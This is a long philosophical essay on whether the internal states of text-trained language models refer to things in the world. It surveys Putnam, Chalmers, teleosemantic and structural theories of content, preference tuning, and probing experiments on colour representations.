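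Putnam argued that even fixing a sentence's truth value in every possible situation doesn't fix what its words refer to. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe his example, which uses the invented words "cat\*" and "mat\*". In situations where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" refers to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, they refer to cats and mats. In all other situations both refer to quarks, and no quark is on another. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is therefore true in exactly the same situations as "A cat is on a mat", though the words often refer to quite different things.

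Two replies are meant to rule out the strange interpretations. The first is from David Lewis, who argued in 1984 that only fairly natural classes of things are eligible to be referents. Suppose there are 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, and we swap only Tom and Rex. The word "dog" will now apply to 999 dogs and one cat, which is not a natural class. Lewis's proposal excludes this swap, but as Abbott and Hauser point out, he accepted that some indeterminacy remains. Swapping all the dogs with all the cats might be harder to exclude, since "dog" would then apply to all and only the cats, which are also a natural class. Lewis would have to rely on words such as "chases", which would stand for unnatural relations after the swap.

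The other reply is that "Rex" refers to the dog because the dog, not the cat, played the right causal part in people's use of the name. Putnam objected that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", which gives someone more sentences to reinterpret. If "causes" can mean something else, saying that the dog causes uses of "Rex" doesn't settle what the name refers to. But the causal theorist holds that reference depends on what actually caused what, whether or not anyone has written a theory about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* reports that Putnam eventually gave the argument up.

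The argument still succeeds against one kind of theory. If a symbol's content consisted only of its relations to other symbols, nothing would make "Rex" refer to the dog and not the cat. This applies to the sentences in a person's head as much as to a language model. But the argument doesn't rule out reference in text-only models, because they have a causal history as well as relations among symbols. The dog's barking led someone to write "Rex barks", and that sentence went into the training text. The swap keeps every sentence true, but it doesn't preserve the link between each sentence and what caused someone to write it.

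### Would the model's states be about words?

If causes determine reference, a text-only model raises a new difficulty, because the causes closest to it are words. Prinz's argument about detectors makes this especially clear. He was writing about human concepts, so applying his argument to text-only models is an inference from his premises, not a conclusion he draws.

On Prinz's first three premises, a concept refers to what reliably activates it through a perceptual detector. A text-only model has only one input system, which takes in tokens, so any detector it has for dogs must be a detector for patterns in text. Suppose a state D inside the model becomes active whenever the text is about dogs. The word "dog" activates D, as do "beagle" and "fetched the stick". A dog in the room has no effect on D unless someone types something about it, and a typed joke about a dog that never existed activates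 D just as well.

Prinz's two conditions both seem to imply that D represents words rather than dogs. In nearby possible worlds, D covaries much better with text about dogs than with dogs themselves, and the first thing that activated D was a piece of text. D would then still be a concept, but of a certain kind of writing, and a model full of such concepts would represent text well.

A defender of text-only models would gain little by following the 2006 reviewer of Prinz's book in denying the third premise, that detectors are perceptual. Whatever the model's detector consists of, it still receives only text.

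It would be better to deny that a detector whose inputs are words can track only words. The inference needs this premise, though Prinz never states it. His account of electrons counts against it, since he thinks most people track them through the word "electron". If text can be a sign of electrons for someone who doesn't know how they are detected, it might be a sign of dogs for a language model. Given his distinction between nominal and real content, D could then detect the textual appearance of dogs while referring to the animals.

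This defence has a gap, though. The real content of a concept depends on the kind of thing that caused it, and D was caused by pieces of text, whose kind might be a kind of writing. The defender has to explain why D refers to the animals further back in the causal chain rather than to the writing. People who learn about electrons from experts also face this distality problem, but it is most awkward for the model, because people have other concepts that don't depend on words, while every one of the model's concepts has text as its nearest cause.

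### Chalmers's pure thinkers

Harnad assumes, as do Floridi and colleagues, that a mind needs senses, or something like them, before it can think about anything. The philosopher David Chalmers denies this. He breaks the argument he opposes into two premises: language models lack sensory capacities, and genuine thought requires them.

Chalmers responds to the second premise with the pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. He finds a forerunner in the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, seeing nothing, with his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence. The man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has eyes and skin but isn't using them. Chalmers prefers to imagine an AI system with no inputs at all that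 starts by thinking that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

Chalmers argues that if we can coherently conceive of a being that thinks without senses, such a being is possible unless something defeats that inference. A discovery about the nature of thought might do so. Just as chemists found that all water is H2O, someone might find that all thinking involves a particular kind of state, and that this state requires senses. Chalmers considers several candidates for this state and finds a similar weakness in each.

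One reason to think that training on text alone rules out reference to the world is Prinz and Barsalou's view that all concepts are at least partly sensory. Chalmers finds this plausible for the concept of red but much less so for the concept of two. Even if it were true of human beings, other systems might have concepts of a different sort, and Barsalou himself allows that an AI system might have amodal ones. Another reason is externalism, the view that content depends on a thinker's surroundings. Putnam's Twin Earth case is a good argument that thoughts about water depend on what is in the local rivers, but there is no comparable case for "two plus two is four". Theories that tie thought to the body or to action also seem right about some thoughts but not all.

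Describing a being without senses that thinks about numbers doesn't explain what makes its states about numbers. Chalmers says he isn't offering a theory of content, although he is sympathetic to the view that concepts such as "and" and "two" get their content from the part they play in reasoning. He calls his arguments quick and far from conclusive, and they are strongest against people who treat it as obvious that thinking requires senses.

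He also admits that a pure thinker's thoughts would be severely limited. It could think about itself, logic and mathematics, and about general matters such as objects, causes and laws. It could suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts, or that there are quantities related by certain equations. It could not fully grasp what redness, pain or loudness is, and perhaps not what walking or dancing is. It could have a mathematical idea of space but might lack the one we get from seeing things laid out around us. It couldn't think "that one" about something in front of it. It probably couldn't think about Barack Obama or water as such either, because these thoughts require a connection to them. At best it could think of Obama by description, as whoever has certain features.

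Putnam's argument suggests that even the permitted thoughts about the outside world may be less definite than they look. If a hypothesis is only that some quantities are related in some pattern, almost any world with enough things in it will contain something that fits. Chalmers can reply that his pure thinker also has concepts of cause and law, which restrict what counts as a fit. He thinks it is hard to construct a Twin Earth case for these concepts. But the reply works only if something already makes the thinker's concept of cause refer to causation.

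Language models differ from pure thinkers because they receive text. Chalmers therefore introduces a pure "thinker/talker", which has no senses like ours but can take in and produce language, and so could think about much more than a pure thinker. After receiving sentences about Obama's presidency and birthplace, it could think about Obama himself, much as people can think about strangers they read about in a newspaper. The token "Obama" exists partly because of Obama, so language connects the thinker/talker to him causally. For the same reason, two identical thinker/talkers on Earth and Twin Earth would refer to different liquids by "water". If a friend writes "That person is hungry", the thinker/talker could pick up the friend's reference and think about that person too.

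A model trained on text alone would understand redness only in part, like a scientist who has read everything about colour without ever leaving a black-and-white room. But partial understanding is enough for reference. When the scientist asks which animals see red, she is asking about red.

Chalmers does not claim that language models are thinker/talkers. He leaves open whether they think or understand at all, since some objections have nothing to do with the senses, such as that models lack consciousness or don't intend to communicate. In his slides for a debate that March, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), Chalmers separates behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding. He thinks models of the time may have had the behavior but not the experience, and that any further question about whether they "really" understand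 is partly verbal.

Whether a model's states refer is not a verbal question in the same way, and Chalmers's case for thinker/talkers bears on it more than his case for pure thinkers does. The thinker/talker case doesn't need the claim that thought can start from nothing. It relies on the fact that people refer to things they know only from other people's words. But those people already had concepts when they encountered the words, and Chalmers stipulates that his thinker/talker can already think and understand language. A model has neither ability when training starts. Its causal connection to Obama runs through the word "Obama", and a theory of content still has to explain why the state at the end of that chain is about the man.

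## What could make a text-trained system's internal states about the world?

The simplest explanation of how a model's state could be about Obama is that the word "Obama" already refers to him, and the model inherits that reference. Philosophers have also tried to explain a model's content by how its states interact, how their arrangement matches the world, and what training preserved them to do.

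### Words that already refer

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 1970 that names refer through chains of use. Someone names a thing, and others learn the name and pass it on. The only thing many people believe about Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. Richard Dedekind discovered them first, but these people are still talking about Peano when they use his name, because their use of it goes back to him.

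Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this kind of view to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they hold that a model takes in more than strings of letters, because people have a history of using those strings to refer. If ants happened to trace the letters of "Peano" in the sand, the marks would not refer to anyone. But a model prints "Peano" because people wrote about Peano, so its word has the kind of history that reference requires.

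Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker she got it from. If she likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, she has started a new chain of use. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that all meaning requires such intentions, because every expression has many possible interpretations and only a speaker's attitudes can select one. It also argues that a model can't intend to refer to things, because its training text gives it no information about them. This second claim is hard to accept, since text carries information about the things people write about. The requirement for intentions is a more serious challenge, but an intention to refer to Napoleon is itself a state about Napoleon, so we can't rule out that a model has one until we know whether its internal states can be about anything.

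Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words can refer, their account may explain only its output. A printing press also produces copies of "Peano" that refer to Peano, but nothing inside the press is about him. Grindrod (2024) similarly argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a model's sentences can have meaning because they belong to an existing language, whether or not its internal states meet the conditions for mental content. The vectors inside a model aren't English words, and no community has used them to talk about anything.

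Unlike printing presses, though, models can invent names. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised this problem in 2024 for the view that models only transmit what people have written. Suppose a model reads reports of several thefts and starts calling the unknown thief "the Magpie". No earlier speaker used the name for this thief, so its reference can't come from a chain of earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald suggest we could explain such cases by supposing the model has beliefs and intentions. A more cautious explanation is that "the Magpie" gets its reference from the words "the unknown thief", which the model inherited from earlier speakers.

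An internal state might still inherit reference by acting as a label. If a state D is attached to the word "dog", and "dog" refers to dogs, perhaps D refers to dogs too. Being amodal would not prevent this, since names are also arbitrary. But attachment to a word doesn't settle whether D is about dogs or about the word itself. When a proofreader writes "dog" in a list of words to check, her note is about the spelling, not the animal.

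### The part a state plays in reasoning

Conceptual role theories hold that a state gets its meaning from how it interacts with other states. Someone who can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and can infer the longer sentence from "it is cold" and "it is wet", seems to fully understand "and". Similarly, a person's concept of an uncle might consist largely of her readiness to infer that an uncle is male and has a niece or nephew.

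Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models probably capture a good deal of meaning through conceptual roles. Because these roles are relations among internal states, they concluded, nobody can tell whether a model has them just from its design, its training text or the task it trained on. To show that a model's states lack meaning, a critic would therefore have to examine how those states relate to each other, not just point out that the model "only predicts the next word".

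Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this may be the right account of logical words. If a model has learned the role of "and", its state for "and" may be as meaningful as such a state can be. But logical words are a small, special group because they don't stand for things in the world. For "dog", the conceptual role account faces Putnam's argument, since swapping the cat and the dog throughout leaves every inference unchanged.

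Piantadosi and Hill do not think this matters much, because they regard reference as an inessential part of meaning. They may be right about meaning, since someone can know a lot about what "unicorn" means although it refers to nothing. But we can't use a theory that leaves out reference to determine whether D is about dogs.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) goes further and argues that language models count against explaining meaning by representation at all. It notes that a model has access to the world only through its training text, people's ratings of its answers and what users type. People can alter all of these as they please, so nothing in principle guarantees that the model's states match the facts. On this reading, when a model calls a claim true, it only expresses its commitment to the claim. But the lack of a guarantee seems a weak reason to give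 up on representation. If a child's teachers lie to her about Napoleon, she ends up with false beliefs, and they are false only because they are about him.

Conceptual role may work better as half of an account of content. Causes could make a state about dogs, while its role makes it a way of thinking of dogs as animals that bark and need walking. This would explain how Anna can have two files on one dog, and it would apply whether the state is a picture or an arbitrary symbol. A role doesn't depend on an interpreter, so the content it supplies would be the model's own. For most words, though, role alone would not make a state about anything in the world.

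### Matching the structure of the world

The relations among a model's internal states might correspond to relations among things in the world, as distances on a street map correspond to distances in the town. Paris is about 390 kilometres from Lyon, Lyon is about 280 from Marseille, and Paris is about 660 from Marseille. Suppose a model's vectors for these pairs of cities lie 3.9, 2.8 and 6.6 units apart. Anyone who knew which vector went with which city, and that one unit corresponded to 100 kilometres, could then read the distances off the vectors.

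Structural theories of representation suit text-only models because a model could learn a structure without contact with the things that have it. For example, people write more about trips between nearby towns than distant ones, so how often two towns are mentioned together partly reflects the distance between them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply structural theories, among others, to language models, and think that research on the models' internals gives good reason to reject scepticism about whether they represent anything.

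However, correspondences are easy to find. Three pebbles lying 39, 28 and 66 centimetres apart match the cities just as well, and they aren't about France. Worse, the model's vectors match the pebbles as well as they match the cities. The philosopher Iwan Williams, who has examined this approach to language models, argues that a correspondence isn't enough unless the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task. Nobody navigates by the pebbles, but a driver exploits the match between her map and the roads, because she would get lost if they differed.

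We can test whether a model uses the arrangement of its city vectors. If a researcher moved the vector for Lyon closer to the one for Marseille, and the model then gave a shorter travel time between the cities, the distance between the vectors would be affecting its answer. If its answers stayed the same, the correspondence between the vectors and the map might be a by-product that only the researcher uses.

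Even a positive result would leave a difficulty that Williams recognises. The driver succeeds by arriving in Lyon, but a text-only model succeeds by producing the right words, so its arrangement of vectors might be a map of how people write about cities. One can reply that people write about the cities as they do largely because of where the cities are, so a full explanation of why the arrangement works would have to mention the distances between them. This reply seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the vectors represent those distances or the distances are only part of the reason the vectors are useful.

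This is the only approach on which a symbol's form matters. A single arbitrary symbol such as DOG has no structure that could match anything, so it would need to belong to a set of symbols whose relations match those in the world. The model's city vectors form such a set. They could also count as amodal, since a text-only model has no perceptual states for them to resemble. A state can therefore match the structure of the world without resembling a perceptual state.

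### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the fullest case that a text-only model's internal states can be about the world. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and hold that only referential grounding is essential, because the others connect representations to other representations. Communicative grounding, for example, depends on what the speakers already mean. Epistemic grounding has the same limit. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, looked up symptoms in a set of medical rules that were themselves symbols.

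In the final version of their paper (February 2026), they take two conditions for referential grounding from function-based theories of content. First, a state must carry information about a thing because of some causal connection with it, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because it carried that information, which makes carrying it the state's function. The system must also use the information, since otherwise every effect would represent its cause.

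Some neurons in the visual cortex meet both conditions for edges. Edges make them fire, later stages of vision use the signal, and natural selection preserved the neurons because of that use. The history condition also allows for error. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, people see the edges of a triangle where none exist, and the neurons that fire are failing to do what selection preserved them for.

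Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models meet the information condition fairly easily. People's dealings with things shape what they write, and the text shapes the model. Even the order of words often follows the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici". The connection is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium only because others have told them about it. On this view, a model is one more link in a chain of testimony. In a later blog post on the paper, they concede that a model's complete dependence on such chains makes it substantially different from the biological case.

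Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the history condition much harder to meet. The immediate function of a language model is to predict the next token, and success at that doesn't depend on how things are in the world. A model would need a further function that it performs by predicting tokens and whose success does depend on the world, such as describing it accurately. They look for such a function first in the later stages of training.

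### Training on people's preferences

After pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to make it useful. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate good responses to requests. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to predict people's preferences and uses its scores as rewards. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

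Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare a model's responses only for truth. Suppose someone asks the model for the capital of Australia, and it gives "Sydney" a probability of 50 per cent and "Canberra" 40 per cent. The judges prefer "Canberra", so training raises its probability relative to "Sydney" and strengthens the internal states that favoured it. After many such questions, the remaining states are those that carried the information needed for true answers. Carrying that information is then their function, and when the model gives a false answer, they have failed by a standard outside the text.

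Preference tuning also rewards answers that help people and don't cause harm, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think these standards depend on the world too. But they limit the argument to domains where tuning has emphasised accuracy. If no judge compared answers about medieval pottery, or about anything that drew on the same states, the argument would give no reason to think the model's states for glazes and kilns are about glazes and kilns.

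Grindrod objects that models were already impressive before preference tuning, so it would be odd for such a marginal procedure to make the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and content are separate matters. Very simple animals have states with content, and a system could produce impressive text without having any such states. On their account, preference tuning adds a new standard for success, even if it adds little to the model's abilities.

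This is a good reply, but some of the oddness remains. Preference tuning mostly adjusts states that pre-training has already built, so D may have the same effects before and after tuning. A possible answer is that D could gain a new function when training begins to preserve it because it helps produce true answers. Feathers, similarly, may have kept animals warm long before they helped any of them fly, and they gained a new function once selection began to preserve them for flight. We would then need evidence that tuning preserves D for this reason and doesn't merely leave it undisturbed.

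*Are language models rational?* (2024) suggests a different role for tuning. On its account, a model's states may already represent the world after pre-training without being beliefs, because pre-training doesn't hold them to a standard of truth. Tuning that rewards truthful answers could add that standard and turn the states into beliefs. On this view, an untuned model's states may already be about dogs, whereas on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view they are about dogs only if pre-training can supply functions of its own.

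### What prediction alone might select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière think pre-training sometimes can, though they are more tentative about this. Their argument is based on efficiency. During pre-training, a token that the model gave probability *p* counts as an error of size −log *p*. With logarithms to base 2, this is 1 bit if the probability was one half and 3 bits if it was one eighth. The total error over a text is also the length of the shortest code into which the model's predictions could compress it, so learning to predict text well and learning to compress it are the same task.

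People can describe the same fact in many ways. Suppose a body of text reports 1,000 facts, each in the same 50 wordings. A model that memorised the text would have to store 50,000 sentences. A model that stored the facts and the wordings separately would need only 1,050 items, and could also predict a sentence that states a familiar fact in a wording it had not seen used for that fact. Training therefore pushes a model with limited storage to develop states that track the facts behind the sentences.

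The argument shows that internal states about the world would be useful, but not that training produces them. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect it to do so only in limited domains. Their best example is a model that was trained on lists of moves in a board game and seems to keep track of the board. Games suit the argument because fixed rules determine which moves can come next. Ordinary writing has few rules of this kind, and there may be easier ways to predict much of it than keeping track of what it describes.

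They also suggest that a model might acquire temporary functions from its prompt. If a prompt pairs several colour words with numerical codes for the colours, the model may pick up the task and give the right code for a new word, although its parameters don't change. Some researchers think the model undergoes a kind of learning as it processes such examples. If so, it might briefly select states because they help it get the colours right. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it depends on a disputed theory of how models learn from prompts.

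Goldstein and Levinstein agree that training is a form of artificial selection, but point out that mutations are random, whereas training changes each parameter in the direction that reduces error. This probably makes no difference to whether a state has a function, because on function-based theories that depends on why the state persisted, not on whether it first arose by chance.

### Dogs or the word "dog"?

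Functions helped with the distality problem in the case of the frog because food keeps frogs alive and retinal images don't. For a language model in pre-training, the same reasoning seems to imply that D represents the word "dog" rather than the animal. D persists because it helps to predict tokens, and a correct prediction counts the same whether the writer was describing a real dog, inventing one or telling a lie.

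*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that tuning redirects them towards what people believe. Suppose most judges think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. They will prefer answers that agree, and training will weaken any state that leads the model to deny it. People's beliefs explain the judges' preferences both here and in the Canberra case, but the truth explains them only in the Canberra case. If a state's function is whatever best explains its survival, tracking human belief looks like a better candidate than tracking the truth.

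Coelho Mollo and Millière don't try to solve this problem in general. In a footnote, they say that traditional worries about the exact content of representations are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. They would presumably ask which content best explains what a model can do.

That gives them a reasonable reply about pre-training. D responds to "dog", "beagle" and "fetched the stick", and perhaps to French and Chinese words as well. These have no letters or sounds in common, so it would be hard to describe D as a detector of any word, but people use all of them to talk about dogs. Dretske made a similar point about animals that can learn any number of ways to detect the same thing. If D also responds correctly to descriptions that never occurred in training, a list of words will not explain its success.

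But D might still represent text about dogs, rather than the word or the animal. This would fit every case in which D helped the model, including stories about dogs that never existed. The stories don't show that D is about text, since Anna's concept of dogs also becomes active when she reads about Lassie, and nobody concludes that her concept is about text. However, her concept has also helped her avoid being bitten, whereas D has never helped the model deal with real dogs. Someone who thinks D represents the animals therefore has to argue that this is the simpler explanation, and simplicity favours the animals less clearly than success with real dogs would.

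The objection about belief can be answered in part. Judges prefer "Canberra" because they know or have checked that it is the capital, and they believe it is the capital because it is. Millikan requires only that a signal has been right often enough to explain why acting on it works, so a state could have a function that concerns the facts even if some judges were mistaken. But this reply works only if true answers benefit the model apart from the judges' approval. In training, an answer benefits the model when the judges approve of it, whether or not it is true. I expect that, on Millikan's own theory, this counts against the claim that the model's states are about Canberra.

 

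### Images and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model doesn't need images or a robot body for referential grounding, since text-only models can meet both conditions for grounding. They also argue that adding images or a body isn't sufficient, because grounding depends on the model's training history.

One of Coelho Mollo and Millière's examples is CLIP, a system trained to match photographs with captions by giving matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs different ones. This links words to images, but they see no standard of success beyond the matching itself, and doubt that CLIP's states have functions that involve the world. This view fits poorly with their own argument about pre-training. A photograph of a dog and the caption "my dog at the beach" both involve a dog, so tracking dogs would be an economical way to match them. If a model's states can gain the function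 of tracking things in the world because doing so is an economical way to predict text, it is hard to see why they couldn't gain it the same way when a model matches captions.

They give SayCan as an example of a body that adds nothing. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so its states mean whatever they meant before. RT-2 is different because its developers took a model already trained on text and images and trained it to produce a robot's movements. This kind of training can preserve states because they help the robot pick up the right object.

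A body may matter more than Coelho Mollo and Millière allow. If training rewards a robot only when the cup ends up in the rack, then the cup, or at least the reading of the sensor that records the result, explains which internal states survive, rather than the word "cup" or anyone's opinion about cups. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take particular interest in recent systems whose training combines perception, action and success, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. These systems give a much clearer reason to say that a state is about an object, though they don't show that a text-only model's states lack content.

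### Borrowed histories

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, denies that the vector grounding problem has a solution of this kind. (The journal issue is dated 2023, although the article cites work from 2026.) He thinks of grounding as something animals achieve by encountering the world. A cat following a mouse is connected to it without language. A child who learns the word "cat" has usually met cats, and she attaches the word to what she has learned from them. A language model has only the public pattern of how people use the word.

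Cojocariu also thinks that function-based theories lose their force for models. They are convincing for frogs because a frog that kept snapping at shadows would go hungry. But training selects a model for adequate language, and any connection to the world comes from the people who rate its answers. He calls the model's selection history borrowed and its causal relation to things inherited.

A sniffer dog helps show that these complaints are separate. Explosives are of no use to the dog, and its handler decides which finds to reward. The dog's history of selection is borrowed in Cojocariu's sense, but the state that makes it sit down beside a suitcase still seems to be about explosives. So a state can have content even if someone else sets the standard for success. But the dog smells the explosives, whereas a text-only model has no such contact with what its words refer to. Coelho Mollo and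 Millière can answer that people who have only heard of uranium can still think about it. Cojocariu could reply that these people have encountered many other things, but he would need to explain how contact with those things helps them think about uranium.

He adds that no test in language can distinguish grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. This seems right about conversations with a model, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions concern the model's internal states and training, which researchers can investigate without asking it anything.

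Rhee accepts much of Coelho Mollo and Millière's view but thinks it makes reference too simple. Talk of representations "hooking onto" things encourages people to picture reference as a line from one word to one object, which Rhee calls referential atomism. On Rhee's account, a speaker refers to something using a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences and habits of correction. This lets her tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. In a model, the profile would be spread over many parameters, and the context would activate the relevant parts. Rhee complains that Coelho Mollo and Millière don't explain how this works at the level of vectors.

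Profiles may well explain how a model picks the right Paris, but they don't explain what makes a profile about Paris. Anna's file on Rex was about Rex even when most of it was false of him and true of Max. Rhee's own account of the connection is that things shape what people do, which shapes language, then the training text, and then the model's parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière already rely on this causal chain, so Rhee's proposal is better understood as an addition to theirs than as an alternative.

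### Does the content belong to the model?

Rhee calls any reference that a model achieves "derivative", which can mean either that the model got its content from people or that its states have content only because people interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the content depends on people but deny that it needs interpreters. A person's thought about uranium also gets its content from other people's thoughts, but it is still about uranium when nobody is interpreting her. If training has given a model's states the function of carrying information about uranium, they too are about uranium without an interpreter. This function doesn't depend on a symbol's shape, so an amodal state could have it just as a perceptual one could.

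On their view, a model's printed words can then get meaning from the internal states that produced them. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that the words get their reference from the community, regardless of the model's internal states. Both accounts could be true of the same sentence, as they usually are when a person speaks.

One drawback of making content depend on history is that identical networks can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose random starting parameters match, by chance, those of a fully trained model. Like Swampman, it would have no content at first, although it would answer every question just as the trained model does. In another of their cases, a model that has had only pre-training happens to have the same parameters as one that has also had preference tuning. Some states of the tuned model would be about the world, while identical states of the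 other would not. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, nobody could establish what a model's states are about without knowing how it was trained.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also implies that some simple devices have states with representational content. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on their blog post, points out that engineers tune a heating system's controller until its states guide it successfully, and asks how a language model differs. A defender of the account can accept that such a controller represents temperature, because representing something in this sense doesn't require understanding or consciousness. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models have either.

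Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that advanced language models understand language and have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, though they leave consciousness aside. They start from ordinary descriptions of what models do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from a theory of content or the workings of the network, and argue that these descriptions are literally true. They reason that a model that answers a question presumably knows something and therefore believes it, and a belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia is about Canberra. They don't consider the lack of senses or a body an obstacle, and point out that people also differ a good deal in what they can sense and do.

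A critic who doubts that a model's words are about anything will object to the first step, saying that the model produces text that looks like an answer and that we call this answering out of convenience. Cappelen and Dever reply that we need a good reason to dismiss an obvious description as loose talk, and that the usual reasons rest on theories less certain than the description. This is a fair point against anyone who rules out thought in models because they are "just" predicting words. But a search engine of the 1990s also answered questions in some sense, and few people would say that it had beliefs, so answering questions isn't enough to show that a system has them.

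Their approach also doesn't explain which internal states have content or how they got it. A model could have beliefs about dogs even if no single vector such as D stood for dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière's approach does explain what would make a particular state about something, but it falls well short of showing that a model thinks.

Both pairs of philosophers think models might have contents unlike any human concept. Training might preserve a state because it tracks a feature of the world that helps with prediction but that people have no word for. D might then be about a grouping in the world that includes most dogs, a few wolves and certain toys, rather than about dogs exactly.

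## What has been found inside language models?

Researchers can record a language model's vectors while it runs, change them, and see how this affects its behavior. These experiments can show whether a model has the kinds of states that the philosophical accounts require, though they can't settle what makes a state about something.

### Probes and interventions

Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One might explain the mistake by saying that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) gives three criteria that the model's internal states must meet for such an explanation to be correct. The states must carry information about the property, here whether a word is a noun or a verb. The model must use that information to do its task. And it must be possible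 for the states to misrepresent the property. Many philosophers already accept conditions like these, and Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

Researchers test for information with a probe, a small separate program trained to predict a property from a model's vectors. They run the model on many sentences, record its vector for each one at a chosen layer, and label each vector with the property's value for that sentence. They train the probe on some of the labeled vectors and test it on others. Suppose half the sentences have a singular subject and half a plural one. Without the vector, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe's average error is 0.2 bits, the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits of that information. They might carry more, since a better probe could have a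 smaller error.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her wrist, but that isn't how the child knows her age. A powerful probe may also compute something that the model doesn't. If a model's vectors merely recorded the moves in a chess game, a probe might learn the rules and compute the position from the moves. Researchers therefore often prefer linear probes, which only multiply each number in a vector by a fixed weight and add up the results.

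To test whether a model uses the information in a vector, a researcher has to change the vector while the model is running. If a model completing "The man with the children ___ at us" gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" because it represents the man as singular, then erasing the information about number should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same vector may also carry information about which noun goes with the verb, and a change that damaged this too would make the model fail for a different reason. Harding therefore requires the intervention to leave the vector's other information intact, which real experiments can only approximate.

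To test whether a model's mistake came from misrepresenting a word, a researcher changes the word's vector to what it should have been, for instance so that good probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then correctly classifies the sentence as grammatical, the original vector had misrepresented the word.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a state represents less general. It also drops the requirement that a representation can be wrong, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the requirement redundant for its own purposes. The requirement may well be redundant if the aim is only to explain a model's behaviour, but it is not redundant for the grounding problem, because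 a state that could never be wrong would indicate something only as smoke indicates fire, without representing it.

A more serious limitation is that Harding's criteria concern properties of a model's inputs, and a text-only model's inputs are all text. Even if a state passes every test for the property of being a passage about dogs, it might represent the text rather than the animals. Researchers can't use probes or interventions of this kind to tell which it represents, because their labels apply to passages.

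### Colours and directions

Researchers can compare a model's vectors with measurements that don't come from text. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) did this for colour. They used a survey with 51 naming judgements for each of 330 colour samples. Each sample has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They then put colour words into simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the vectors that text-only models computed for those words.

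The researchers compared the two spaces in two ways. First, they tested whether colours that are close together in CIELAB also have similar vectors, using the 18 most common colour words. A score of 1 would mean that the order of the pairs by similarity was the same in both spaces, and 0 would mean no relation. They also trained a linear probe to predict a sample's position in CIELAB from the vectors of its names. As a control, they shuffled the samples' positions and trained the probe again. The second column of scores shows how much more of the variation the probe explained with the true positions than with the shuffled ones.

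| Source of the word vectors | Agreement on which colours are alike | Success of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Counts of neighbouring words | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |

Text therefore contains much information about how colours look, and the models learn it. But fastText, a much simpler system, did about as well as BERT on the first comparison, and even counts of which words occur near each colour word gave the probe most of the information it needed. The agreement is also coarse. BERT correctly places its vector for "violet" close to those for "purple", "lavender" and "pink" and far from those for "olive" and "black", but Abdou and colleagues found no consistent agreement about the order of colours within such clusters.

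The scores also depended on the sentences containing the colour words. When the researchers gave BERT a colour word by itself, the first score averaged only 0.01 across its layers, perhaps because its training data rarely contained such words alone. A model doesn't seem to have one fixed symbol for red. The researchers also didn't intervene on the vectors, so their results show that the vectors contain the information but not that the models use it.

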